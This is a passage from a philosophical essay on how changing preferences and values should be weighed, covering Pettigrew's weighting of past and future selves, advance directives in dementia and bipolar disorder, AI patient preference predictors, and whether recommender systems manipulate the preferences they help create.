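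The result can depend on whether one averages the selves' utilities before or after calculating expectations. Pettigrew imagines two friends, Maura and Noni, who are thinking of seeing a film called *Washington*, which is either a biography of the president or a political drama. Maura would give the biography 3 and the drama −5, Noni would do the reverse, and each is 75 percent confident that it is the kind she likes. Each therefore expects a utility of 1 from going and 0 from staying at home. Yet the average of their utilities for going is −1 whichever kind of film it is. A person whose beliefs and values will both change can face the same conflict. Pettigrew's solution is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything any of the selves would care about, and to average at that level. This would keep Maura and Noni at home, which seems right, since they agree about going only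 because they disagree about which kind of film it is. But few people could list everything their later selves might care about.

### What could fix the weights

Pettigrew doubts that rationality requires any particular weights, so he looks for considerations that a person might reasonably use to set them.

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates compares the pull of immediate pleasures to the way nearby objects look larger than distant ones. If a pleasure's size doesn't depend on when it occurs, one might give every time in a life equal weight. Pettigrew objects that people would then feel alienated from their own decisions, as critics also say of utilitarianism. The objection is stronger if we divide Aneri's life into more than three selves. If she is twenty and each year counts as one self, forty contented years in the police would easily outweigh everything she has cared about so far.

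She could instead give more weight to selves who share more of her memories, beliefs and values. Since these links usually weaken with time, this would justify some bias toward the near future. The risk of dying before a later benefit arrives can't justify much of that bias. For that risk alone to justify preferring one block of chocolate today to two next week, someone who values each block equally would have to think she is at least 50 percent likely to die within the week.

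The philosopher Arif Ahmed objects that weights based on connectedness make people exploitable. Many of our links to our later selves, such as memories of the last few minutes, vanish almost at once, while others last for decades. So a person will care a lot about an hour's delay that begins now and hardly at all about one that begins in a year, and her preferences will reverse as the year passes. Pettigrew gives an example of how such reversals can lose a person money. A friend offers a woman a free ticket to one musical, and in the morning she pays a little to swap it for a ticket to *Hamilton*. In the afternoon she changes her mind and pays again to swap back, so she has paid twice for a ticket she could have had for free.

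Pettigrew replies that this doesn't make her irrational. Constant preferences would have saved her money here but would have served her worse in other situations, and her morning and afternoon selves disagree about which outcome is better. This reply is good if her values really change, but less convincing if she could foresee the reversal, since she could then have kept her money in the morning.

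### Debts to earlier selves

Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for a person to decide what to do partly by what he wanted ten years ago. When Parfit was young, he wanted above all to be a poet, and he later wondered whether this gave him any reason to write poems once the desire had gone. Most people would probably say no, but they may react differently to Bill, a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. If he shouldn't call one, perhaps his past values still count. Pettigrew thinks Bill has kept his atheist values and that terror tempts him to act against them. He contrasts Bill with Brenda, who finds God in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is fatally injured in a car accident on the way home. She may call a priest, because her values have really changed.

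Pettigrew's own argument for counting past preferences is that a person who has justly benefited from her earlier selves' sacrifices owes their preferences some weight, and more weight the more they gave up. Roshni's late grandmother gave up her painting and country walks to teach her, and Roshni knows that her grandmother wanted her to go to university. Roshni slightly prefers not to go, but she could reasonably let her grandmother's wish tip the balance. Similarly, Blandine wanted for years to be a musician and gave up time with her friends to practice and study. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and she now wants to pursue particle physics. She has offers from both a band and a university, and on Pettigrew's view she should give her earlier preference for music some weight when she chooses.

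The argument runs into trouble with a condition he adds to stop people from buying others' obedience with favors. On this condition, giving something up is not a sacrifice if one does it to get something in return. But Blandine presumably practiced in order to become a musician. That makes her practice an investment, which creates no debt. Pettigrew suggests that her earlier selves may have wanted only to put her in a good position to choose. In that case, however, she can honor what they did by choosing physics. The argument does even less for Parfit's young Russian, who gave up nothing for the landowner's benefit. If the landowner ought to honor the young man's wishes, it must be for some other reason. (Earlier wishes may also have a stronger claim when illness such as dementia has left a person unable to reconsider them.)

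### Putting different selves on one scale

Adding up the selves' utilities makes sense only if they are on the same scale, so Isaacs's difficulty about using other people's utilities also arises within a single life. One could set every self's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. But then a man could raise the utility of his lemon ice cream just by imagining worse and worse tortures, since each would become his new worst outcome and move the ice cream closer to 1.

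Another way to compare Aneri's utilities before and after her training is to look for something whose value stays the same. She will presumably like chocolate ice cream as much after the training as before. But Pettigrew points out that utilities belong to complete outcomes, such as eating the ice cream as a police officer or eating it as a conservation officer, and her training would change how much she values each of these. At most, chocolate still adds as much to an outcome as it used to, which gives the two scales the same unit but not the same zero.

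His own proposal, the matching-intervals solution, relies on her comparing differences. Suppose that before her training she gave police work 2, conservation work 6 and running her own nature reserve 22. Afterwards she judges that police work has risen in her estimation by the old gap between the reserve and conservation work, which puts it at 2 + 16 = 18. She also judges that conservation work has fallen by the old gap between it and police work, which puts it at 6 − 4 = 2. These two judgments fix the zero and the unit of her new scale. If she is now indifferent between some other job and an even chance of these two, that job is worth 10 to her.

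People do make judgments of this kind about how they have changed, but Aneri has to choose before the self who could make them exists. She can ask serving officers, but they may not remember accurately what they used to value. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on transformative experience reports that Paul also doubts whether such comparisons are meaningful. It also mentions research on how disabled people judge their own welfare, which suggests that the comparisons are difficult. Even a moderate error could matter. If Aneri's future utility for police work were 12 instead of 18, equal weights would give police work only about 5.3, and she should choose conservation.

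### The later self as a third party

Paul's other objection is that Pettigrew's method treats a person's future self as a third party. Friends choosing a restaurant can average their tastes, but Aneri expects to be the police officer whose values she is weighing. If that officer seems like a stranger to her, putting an 18 in her calculation doesn't make the officer more familiar.

Pettigrew can reply that the formula applies however close the selves are. Married couples weigh each other's wishes even though they aren't strangers, and the weights can reflect how closely Aneri is connected to each of her selves. The officer's values count because they would be Aneri's own. If the officer seems alien to her, that is because she would change so much, and any method of choosing would face the same difficulty.

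This seems a fair defense of the arithmetic. But the friends exist whichever restaurant they choose, whereas Aneri's choice determines which future self will exist. She may care what kind of person she becomes, as well as how satisfied that person will be.

### The incentive to become easily satisfied

If people can choose what they will come to value, a weighted sum may reward them for choosing values that are easy to satisfy. Pettigrew calls this the Stoic objection. Suppose a woman in an oppressive society can either campaign for modest reforms or settle down and learn to approve of things as they are. These numbers fit his description:

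| | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| If she campaigns | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| If she learns to approve | 2 | 2 | 9 |

With equal weights, learning to approve scores higher, about 4.3 to 4, even though she could have improved her society. Elster didn't want people to tranquilize themselves by adapting, but by this calculation she should adapt.

One remedy is to give no weight to selves with morally unacceptable values, such as approval of oppression. Pettigrew notes that this would not cover milder cases, in which people give up their commitments for acceptable values that are easier to satisfy. Another remedy is to give the future self less weight. In this example, campaigning wins if that weight is below 2/7. But for any fixed weight above zero, the future self will still determine the choice if she is contented enough. If the weight is 0.1, a utility above 22 is enough.

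Pettigrew therefore suggests giving a self less weight the further its values are from the person's present ones, counting only values that bear on the decision. He applies this to Fernando, who can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity but knows that when he retires he will want his children to have the money. The more strongly his older self wants this, the further that self's values are from Fernando's present ones, and the less weight it gets. Pettigrew says that the stronger desire and the lower weight balance out, but they do so only if the weight falls fast enough. In the example above, the future self's utility is 7 higher than the present self's if the woman learns to approve, so its weight must be below 2/7. If the difference were 16, the weight would have to be below 1/8.

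If the weight falls this fast, some later selves get too little. The nine-year-old who would trade his college fund for football stickers has very different values from those he will have at thirty, but he would be wrong to ignore his later values for that reason. Pettigrew raised a similar worry in his earlier paper on transformative experience. He thought something would have gone wrong if he decided not to adopt a child only because a parent's values are so unlike his present ones. Preferences about which values to have wouldn't help, because they would probably change too. Giving future selves no weight at all would remove the incentive completely, but it would treat the child and the prospective parent even worse.

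Distance measures how much a person's values would change, but not whether she would have good reason to change them. A better weighting would also depend on why the future self is content. The woman who learns to approve of oppression may do so only because approval is more comfortable, whereas the thirty-year-old understands what an education is worth. One could give less weight to selves whose values come from covert influence or a lack of alternatives, without claiming any one set of values is correct. But this requires a separate test for which changes deserve respect. Aneri, for instance, would need to know whether police training teaches people to see the value of discipline or merely wears down their wish to decide for themselves.

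## Advance directives and the authority of earlier wishes

Parfit's landowner has lost his ideals, but he can still explain why he gave them up. People with advanced dementia often can't explain or even remember what they used to care about, so doctors and relatives have to decide how much weight their earlier wishes deserve. Some patients have left an advance directive, a document in which they stated, while they could still make their own medical decisions, how others should treat them if they lost that ability.

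In debates about advance directives, philosophers most often discuss Margo, a woman in her fifties with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described in 1991. She enjoyed mystery novels, though her place in the book jumped around from day to day, and she painted much the same picture at every art class. Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin who wrote about Odysseus) imagined that Margo had once signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. Suppose she now has pneumonia that antibiotics would cure.

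### Ronald Dworkin's argument for obeying the directive

Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests from critical interests. Experiential interests are interests in having experiences we enjoy. For example, Dworkin says that people who don't enjoy a game he likes are making no mistake, and that their lives are no worse for it (quoted in Bae, *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives*). Critical interests are interests in what makes a life good as a whole, and people can be wrong about these. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* gives the example of parents who willingly lose sleep to bring up their children.

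Dworkin thinks autonomy deserves respect because it lets people shape their lives by their own convictions. The reason can't just be that people are good judges of their own interests, since we let them make choices that we know are bad for them. Shaping one's life by one's convictions requires some grasp of that life as a whole, which Margo no longer has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* uses the term "precedent autonomy" for cases in which others carry out a decision the patient actually made earlier, in anticipation of her present circumstances.

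His argument for letting Margo die can be set out like this:

1. When Margo signed the directive, she was competent and it expressed her considered view of what would make her life go well.
2. Her critical interests survive her loss of interest in them, and they outweigh her present pleasures.
3. She can no longer make an autonomous decision that would replace the earlier one.
4. The woman who signed the directive and the woman with pneumonia are the same person.
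5. So respect for her autonomy and concern for her good both require doctors to follow the directive.

The claim that critical interests survive is often plausible. If a nursing home serves beef to a lifelong vegetarian who has forgotten her principles, her family may reasonably object even though she enjoys it. But serving her lentils instead deprives her of very little, whereas following Margo's directive would take away everything Margo now enjoys. The vegetarian's case therefore supports the second premise's claim that critical interests survive, but not its claim that they outweigh all other interests.

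### Margo's present interests, values and identity

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser rejects the second premise. She thinks doctors should consider how Margo's life is for her now. Margo no longer cares about the overall shape of her life, so she would gain nothing from an ending that fits it and would lose a life she likes. Dresser also doubts the first premise in many real cases. A surgeon has to explain an operation before a patient can validly consent to it, but nobody has to explain dementia before someone signs a directive. Some people also take life as it comes and have no settled view of it as a whole.

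Margo's contentment may be a symptom of her illness, as a defender of Dworkin could reply, but her pleasure is still real. Healthy people have also underestimated the quality of other patients' lives, as emergency staff did in Gerhart's study of spinal injuries. But Dresser's view gives people very little control over a stage of life that many dread. If Margo's earlier convictions had no authority, her doctors could also ignore her wish to live near her daughter once she had stopped asking for it.

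Jaworska's *Respecting the Margins of Agency* asks whether to give priority to the preferences a patient had before her dementia or to those she has now. Jaworska rejects Dworkin's third premise for many patients in the early and middle stages of Alzheimer's. In her view, autonomy requires the capacity to value things, and a person can value something without being able to survey her whole life. Like Watson, she separates valuing from merely wanting. A person who values something thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and her self-respect usually depends partly on how well she lives up to it. One of Jaworska's examples is a retired scientist with Alzheimer's who dismissed the games at his day center as "filler" but was proud of helping a psychologist with his research. He couldn't have planned the project, but other people could plan it for him.

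Jaworska's account better describes what many patients have lost and kept, because Alzheimer's usually damages memory early and may leave a person's values intact for years. Its implications for Margo are less clear. If she enjoys painting only as she enjoys a sandwich, Jaworska's argument gives no reason to set the directive aside, and any case for the antibiotics has to rest on Dresser's argument. But if she would be ashamed to let her art teacher down, she still has values, and her present wishes count in their own right.

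The fourth premise is also open to challenge. On some theories, a person continues to exist only as long as enough of her memories, intentions and character do. If dementia has destroyed these, the woman who signed the directive no longer exists, and she had no more right to refuse antibiotics for the present patient than for a stranger. But then the patient wouldn't own Margo's house or be the mother of Margo's children, and Margo's heirs could claim their inheritance while the patient was still alive. Few people would accept these consequences. The view also doesn't fit the reason people sign such directives, which is that they fear living with dementia themselves. It is more plausible that Margo has survived but is only weakly connected to her earlier self, and that her earlier wishes therefore count for less, though, as with Parfit's Russian, it remains unclear how much less.

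### Euthanasia in a Dutch nursing home

On April 22, 2016, a doctor at a nursing home in The Hague ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia. According to the Supreme Court of the Netherlands' *Procurator General of the Supreme Court brings appeal in cassation* (2019), the woman had written, while competent, that she wanted to die if she had severe dementia and could no longer avoid institutional care. But in a later version of her directive, she wrote that she wanted euthanasia when she herself thought the time was right, and by 2016 she couldn't make that judgment. At the home she often said she wanted to die, but at other times she said she didn't want to yet. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. The woman moved while the doctor was giving her the lethal drugs, and her relatives held her.

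*Mutatis mutandis on euthanasia and advanced dementia in the Netherlands* reports that five bodies ruled on the case. A review committee found that the doctor had not met the legal requirements, and disciplinary tribunals sanctioned her. Prosecutors charged her with murder, the first such prosecution since the Dutch euthanasia act came into force in 2002, but a district court acquitted her in September 2019. The Procurator General then took the criminal and disciplinary cases to the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

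In its judgment of April 21, 2020, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) held that a doctor may act on an earlier written request from a patient whom advanced dementia has left unable to express her will. It set these conditions:

- The request must specifically ask for euthanasia in that situation. Doctors may interpret it in light of other evidence of what the patient intended, as well as its wording.
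- The doctor must not go ahead if the patient's behavior or words show that her condition isn't the one she described in her request.
- She must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. This usually means physical suffering from another illness, but a patient can also suffer unbearably from the dementia itself.
- There is reason for the doctor to consult two independent physicians instead of the usual one.

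The Court added that a doctor may give a sedative beforehand if the patient might react unpredictably. It upheld the acquittal. Dutch News' *Supreme Court clears euthanasia doctor of murdering severe dementia patient* (2020) reports that the Court also struck down the doctor's reprimand, although a ruling in this type of appeal has no legal consequences for the parties.

Under the ruling, as in Dworkin's view, an earlier decision can be enough even if the patient can't confirm it. But a Dutch doctor couldn't lawfully give euthanasia to someone as cheerful as Margo, however clearly she had asked for it, because she isn't suffering, and here the law is closer to Dresser's view. Margo's directive only refuses treatment, though, and in many countries a valid refusal binds doctors whether or not the patient is suffering. The condition about behavior is harder to classify. The Court treats what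 the patient does and says as evidence of whether she is in the situation she foresaw, while Jaworska would also ask whether "not yet" expressed something the woman still valued.

The ruling interpreted the 2002 act without changing its wording, but it changed the guidance for doctors. The medical profession had generally held that a doctor must still be able to communicate with the patient to some extent, which was stricter than the law. In November 2020 the review committees revised their code to follow the ruling, so that a doctor need not agree on the time or manner of euthanasia with a patient who can no longer understand the question. Such cases remained rare after the ruling, at fewer than ten a year.

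Wijsbek (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, calls the end of the legal debate provisional. The Dutch Bishops' Conference, in its *Reaction* to the judgment (2020), questioned whether a declaration signed four years earlier still expressed the woman's actual will. That is a fair question about any old document, but a more recent one wouldn't answer it either if the patient no longer has a settled will on the matter.

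### Asking for treatment one will later refuse

People with bipolar disorder sometimes want a directive for the opposite purpose. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022) defines a self-binding directive as one in which a person consents in advance to involuntary admission and treatment during a future mental health crisis. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) describes people who know that mania will almost certainly cause them enormous damage and want others to step in, even by force. Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008.

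In these cases the earlier wish and the later refusal conflict just as sharply as in Margo's, but the patient can expect to recover, which weakens several objections. She has usually been through an episode before, so she knows far more about mania than most people who sign a directive know about dementia. Her usual values will probably return within weeks or months, so it is hard to say that the person who signed has ceased to exist. She can also revise the directive after each episode if she thinks her doctors stepped in too early or treated her badly, which Margo will never be able to do. Treatment also protects the present patient's future, unlike Margo's directive, which would lead to her death.

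In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) asked people on a British charity's mailing list whether others should respect a person's advance plan even if she no longer agrees with it when ill. Of 932 people with bipolar disorder, 77 percent thought this was a good idea and 10 percent didn't. The researchers analyzed 565 written explanations. Among the 463 people who gave reasons in favor, 89 percent said illness distorted their thinking. Of the 65 who gave reasons against, 40 percent thought their thinking when ill was valid, and about half worried about how such directives would work in practice.

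People who had experienced compulsory treatment were not noticeably more opposed to self-binding. Thirty-six percent of those in favor had been through involuntary detention, compared with 25 percent of those against. But only about 5.6 percent of the people on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, and the question opened with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea. The question also wasn't specifically about forced treatment. *Why have I not been told about this?* reports that 20 percent of participants in the wider survey said they would like to refuse all medication, so some of those who wanted their plans to bind their doctors may have wanted to prevent treatment.

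Majority support also can't show that a particular refusal lacks authority. A doctor may want to act at the first signs of mania, when treatment does the most good but the patient can still make her own decisions. *Binding the Self* (2023) argues that the earlier wish should prevail over the later one only if it better expresses the values the person still has at the later time. This argument fits a patient who still cares about her marriage and savings while mania leads her to risk both. It gives less support to Dworkin's view, because Margo may no longer have the values her directive expressed. It would also count against a directive if the patient's values had changed between episodes and she hadn't updated it.

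### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

Most people never write a directive. In many countries, if one of them loses the ability to decide, her relatives try to choose what she would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. In a 2006 review, David Shalowitz and colleagues found that surrogates correctly predicted patients' wishes only about 68 percent of the time.

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor that would estimate a patient's wishes from surveys of people of similar age, sex and background. Critics objected that such statistics might not reflect the patient's own values or reasons. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed a personalized version, the P4. Developers would train this digital twin of the patient on text by or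 about her, such as her emails, medical records and answers to questions about treatment. Relatives and doctors could ask it what she would want, how strongly, and how much she would want her family involved. Its answers would be advisory, and people could decide in advance whether to allow its use and which data it could draw on.

Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, argues that following even accurate predictions would not respect the patient's autonomy, because respecting autonomy takes more than giving her the treatment she would have wanted. If matching her values were enough, he argues, a doctor could secretly give a competent patient a placebo because she would probably approve. He thinks a P4 could still be worth having, because it could honor a patient's identity and relieve her family of some of the burden.

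Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, reply that respect for autonomy comes in degrees and depends on what is possible. A competent patient's present choice comes first. If she can't choose, doctors should look for a directive, and they should rely on values inferred from other evidence only if there is no directive. This answers the placebo argument, because doctors could have asked the competent patient.

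The ranking also implies that a prediction doesn't have the authority of a decision. Similarly, when a person dies without a will, the law sensibly divides her property roughly as most people would want, but nobody thinks she chose that division, and a valid will overrides it. If a P4's prediction conflicted with a signed directive, it might be good evidence that the patient had changed her mind before she fell ill. But it couldn't revoke the directive, because only she had the authority to do that.

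In a later refinement, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) say the P4 should identify treatments that fit a patient's deeper values, not necessarily those she would have chosen. If she would have refused an injection only because she was terrified of needles, the P4 should recommend it. But a competent patient may refuse an injection for that reason, and doctors normally have to accept her refusal. The P4's recommendation may be good for her, but it isn't the decision she would have made.

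An accurate P4 would not settle how to treat Margo either. Its developers would have to decide which of her preferences mattered before they chose the training data. If they trained it on what she wrote before her illness, it would predict her earlier wishes and leave out how much she enjoys her life now.

### Tests of prediction up to 2026

As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype, but researchers had tried related methods. Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographic data, one used data usually found in medical records, and one included more about personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' own partners,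 and the best reached 70.6 percent. That is only slightly above the usual figure for surrogates, and the study covered only one treatment.

In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 predicted about 70 percent of the choices of simulated patients based on cancer patients' answers. In one experiment, its accuracy rose from 53 percent with five sample answers to 64 percent with ten, then leveled off. Researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind got a more impressive result by giving a model long interviews with 1,052 people. The model matched these people's answers to a general social survey about 85 percent as well as they matched their own answers two weeks later, though the survey wasn't about medical treatment.

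Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, points out that the model in the interview study was given the transcripts as input, while the P4 would be trained on a person's data. She presents a dilemma for the P4. If a patient's messages show what she would want, her family would do better to read the messages themselves, since the family can see when she wrote them and whether she was joking. If the messages show nothing relevant, the model will fill the gap with patterns from other people while sounding as if it knows her. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that would find the relevant passages and quote them with their dates and context.

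Her tool would be easier to check, and families should probably have something like it whatever else they use. But the dilemma leaves out scattered, indirect evidence. A woman may never have mentioned feeding tubes, yet hundreds of her remarks about independence, pain and her grandchildren might together make one answer much more likely. A predictor might find such patterns better than a tired relative could. It would still rely on the woman's attitudes to other things or on other people's attitudes to feeding tubes, so it would face the same dilemma that Villiger raises about parenthood.

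Predictions are also hard to check. If the patient dies, nobody can ask her, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed her mind. Researchers therefore test predictors on healthy people's answers to imaginary cases. These answers aren't always stable. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their wishes about end-of-life care unpredictably. Such changes are a problem for directives too, but a person who signs one has at least had the chance to reconsider it.

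Some of the P4's critics have suggested using it earlier, to draft a directive while the person can still read it, correct it and discuss it with her family. If she signs the draft, it becomes her own decision, and its authority depends on how carefully she read it rather than on how accurate the prediction was. Careful reading matters because a fluent draft in her own style may lead her to believe that she already held the views in it.

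## Testing the origins of preferences that AI systems help produce

A patient who adopts the views in a draft directive gets that preference partly from a language model. AI systems also influence what people want in more ordinary settings. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 2,028 British adults. People who talked for four weeks to a chatbot designed to seek a relationship wanted future AI companionship more than people who talked to one designed to avoid a relationship.

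An AI-shaped preference is one that an AI system's outputs helped to create, strengthen or change. Philosophers developed most of their tests for suspect preferences by thinking about brainwashers, patriarchal families and the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes. A video app is not much like any of these, so it isn't obvious how the tests apply to it.

### Daniel, Elsa and Finley

The researcher Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that people's values can change in legitimate and illegitimate ways, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how they change. Her main examples are three people who come to love jazz.

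Daniel goes to a concert with a friend who adores jazz, and is so bored that he falls asleep. But he suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, until he loves the music as much as she does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion of jazz. Then a recommender system, the software that selects what an app's users see, shows Finley many videos about it. A few weeks later Finley is obsessed, goes to concerts and reads books on jazz.

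All three now love the same music, so Ammann thinks the difference must lie in how they came to love it. She provisionally proposes that a change of values is more legitimate the more the person determined it themselves and the better they could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel sought the music out for what Callard would call a proleptic reason, and he could have given up at any time. Elsa may have freely chosen to go to the first meeting, but the cult's methods then made it hard for her to change course.

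Ammann finds Finley's case mixed. Finley had no idea jazz might be worth exploring and mostly watched whatever came up. The company built the recommender to make money, not to broaden anyone's taste, and such apps can encourage compulsive use, which makes it harder to stop and think. But all of this is far less serious than what the cult did to Elsa.

The two parts of Ammann's test can conflict. A woman who decides after long thought to have a child has determined the change in her values as fully as anyone could, but she can't turn back once the child is born. Ammann accepts that her standard will sometimes rule out good changes, such as pressing a button that would magically make everyone in the world peaceful. Ruling out the button seems acceptable, but ruling out parenthood does not. A better standard would require less opportunity to turn back the more deliberately a person went in.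 Finley went in without deciding anything, so it matters a lot how easily Finley could have stopped.

### What a recommender can learn about endorsement

Finley is glad to love jazz and so passes Frankfurt's test. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, doubts that recommenders usually serve people this well. He agrees with Frankfurt that people are truer to themselves when they act on desires they endorse, and he argues that recommenders use the wrong data to find out which desires those are. In a simplified formula he quotes, a post's score is

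1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time)

minus penalties for probable clickbait, low-quality news and fake accounts. Nothing in the formula represents what the user would like to want.

Suppose someone skips one video and watches the next for twelve seconds. She may enjoy such videos and want more of them. Or she may think they're a waste of time but find them hard to ignore, or her husband may have started talking to her. The recommender gets the same data in each case. Brown also cites an experiment in which Hunt Allcott and colleagues let people set limits on their own phone use that they couldn't easily override. Seventy-eight percent of participants set limits and kept them until the last weeks of the study, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day. This suggests that many of them had been using their phones more than they wanted, and that Finley might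 have found it harder to close the app than it looks.

Brown concludes that current recommenders, by design, lead people away from the desires they endorse. This is true of someone who watches celebrity gossip and despises herself for it. But a feed can also give people new desires that they then endorse, as it did with Finley. One could dismiss Finley's approval, like the deferential wife's, because it has the same source as the desire. But the people who raised the wife probably wanted her to approve of deferring, while a company that trains its software on viewing time doesn't need Finley to approve of anything. Finley's approval is therefore slightly better evidence than hers, unless people who approve of a hobby also watch more videos about it, which they may well do.

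Recommenders can also help people find out what they endorse. The BBC journalist Ellie House noticed that Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and that Spotify had offered her a playlist described as "sapphic", and she came to realize she was bisexual. Brown defends her use of these recommendations because they only raised a question, which she answered herself. By contrast, he imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who keeps seeing posts meant for conservative Muslim women because many Muslims live in her part of London. She mistakenly concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative Muslim woman, and sees less of her family as a result.

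Brown therefore wants recommenders that explain their recommendations and that users can control. He admits that control may hinder discovery, since House would probably never have asked for the playlist that set her thinking.

### Bypassing without a manipulator

The cult's drugs bypassed Elsa's ability to assess what she was coming to value, so on Mele's account her love of jazz isn't autonomous if she is now unable to shed it. Finley could hear the music and judge it. The app could have bypassed that ability only by holding Finley's attention through compulsion rather than interest.

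Many philosophers think that manipulating someone requires an intention, and nobody intended Finley to love jazz. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, explains why it is hard to find an intention in such cases. He imagines Alice, who logs into a social network, sees photos of her friends at parties and grows dissatisfied with her own evenings at home. She then sees an advertisement for concert tickets and buys two. The network's software has learned that people like her often click on such advertisements after seeing such photos. The company may have intended only to make money, and perhaps no employee foresaw the effect on Alice. Whether software can have intentions is also controversial.

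One response is to define intention in a way that fits software. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) attributes an intent to a system if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective, and makes no claim about whether it has a mind. Jessica Pepp and colleagues do without intention altogether. In Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), they explain that an influence is manipulative if it tends to bypass people's reasoning and exists partly because it has this tendency. The second condition excludes cases like that of a man who has just stopped drinking and is suddenly desperate to get drunk when he sees a stranger who looks like the ex-partner he used to drink with. The stranger hasn't manipulated him, because the effect on him doesn't explain the stranger's looks, whereas the effect on users like Alice does explain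 her feed.

Michael Klenk holds a similar view, which *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) applies to automated systems. He thinks manipulators choose a means of influence for its effect and are indifferent to whether it reveals reasons to the other person. Software can meet this description because of its function, even if nobody intended the effect.

On these views, an optimized process can manipulate people, but not every optimized process does. A bookshop that stocks whatever sells also selects its books by their effect on customers. If the app showed Finley more jazz simply because Finley enjoyed it, the app did nothing worse than the bookshop does. Graff adds that often nobody can explain why a neural network produced a particular feed. He therefore holds that a company wrongs its users if it predictably and avoidably puts their autonomy at risk, much as a landlord wrongs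 tenants by exposing them to asbestos, even those who never fall ill.

This is a sensible basis for regulating companies, but we can't use it to judge how much weight Finley's love of jazz deserves, just as finding asbestos in a building doesn't show which tenants are ill. Intention doesn't help either, since no one intended the storm that changed Natalie. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, distinguish between being autonomous and having a right to be treated by others as autonomous. A website designed to trick people violates that right even if its users are too experienced to fall for it. A company's intentions therefore affect whether it respected Finley, but the weight Finley's preference deserves depends on what the videos did.

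For Christman and Colburn, it matters what would happen if Finley found out how the feed worked. Suppose Finley learns that the app kept showing jazz because jazz kept similar users watching, but still loves the music for its harmonies and solos. The app alone then no longer explains the preference. Alice might fail this test, because once her insecurity fades she may no longer see why she wanted to go to the concert.

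Graff also worries about Alice's plan to spend her free evenings learning French. One concert makes no difference to that plan, but if the network reaches her in the same mood night after night, she may never learn the language, even though each outing seemed reasonable. She would be drifting, in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, and we could miss this if we only examined her choices one at a time.

### Narrowed attention

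Recommenders don't usually take options away, whereas the fox's grapes were out of reach. Finley can search for string quartets at any time, but the app narrows the range of things Finley notices. In the process Brown describes, a platform first reduces the available items, possibly millions, to about 500 that might interest a particular user, and then ranks those. If it starts with a million items, it ranks only one in every 2,000.

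Elster's test of freedom doesn't detect this kind of narrowing, because Finley knows nobody is forcing the choice. Finley also lacks the usual symptom of sour grapes, because Finley has come to think better of jazz rather than worse of string quartets. Elster's other sign, reversibility, is more useful. If Finley deletes the app and is still going to concerts a year later, Finley probably learned something about the music from the videos. If the interest fades within weeks, Finley probably just got used to what was available.

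Ammann also worries about preferences that fail to change. She draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, in which people who adopt a simple measure of something they care about, such as grades for learning or daily steps for health, tend to stop noticing what the measure leaves out. Ammann imagines George, who asks an AI assistant to suggest a new hobby. If the assistant works only from the values he already has, its suggestions will be sensible, but he may never encounter anything that changes his mind about what is worth doing. George's preferences will pass tests for a bad origin, since he had them before he used the assistant, but his situation is a milder version of the orphan monk's.

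### Satisfying wants that the system helped create

Researchers commonly describe recommenders as estimating what people prefer and then finding good items for them. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) point out in *Like It or Not* that this description also serves as a justification, because it assumes that satisfying people's preferences makes them better off. They argue that research on recommenders has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and that it relies on outdated economic theories that behavioral scientists and philosophers have undermined. Counting a click as a benefit assumes that the click reveals a preference and that satisfying this preference is good for the user. The first assumption fails for someone who watched a video for twelve seconds because her husband was talking, and the second is doubtful for Elsa, who isn't obviously better off each time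 the cult plays her another record.

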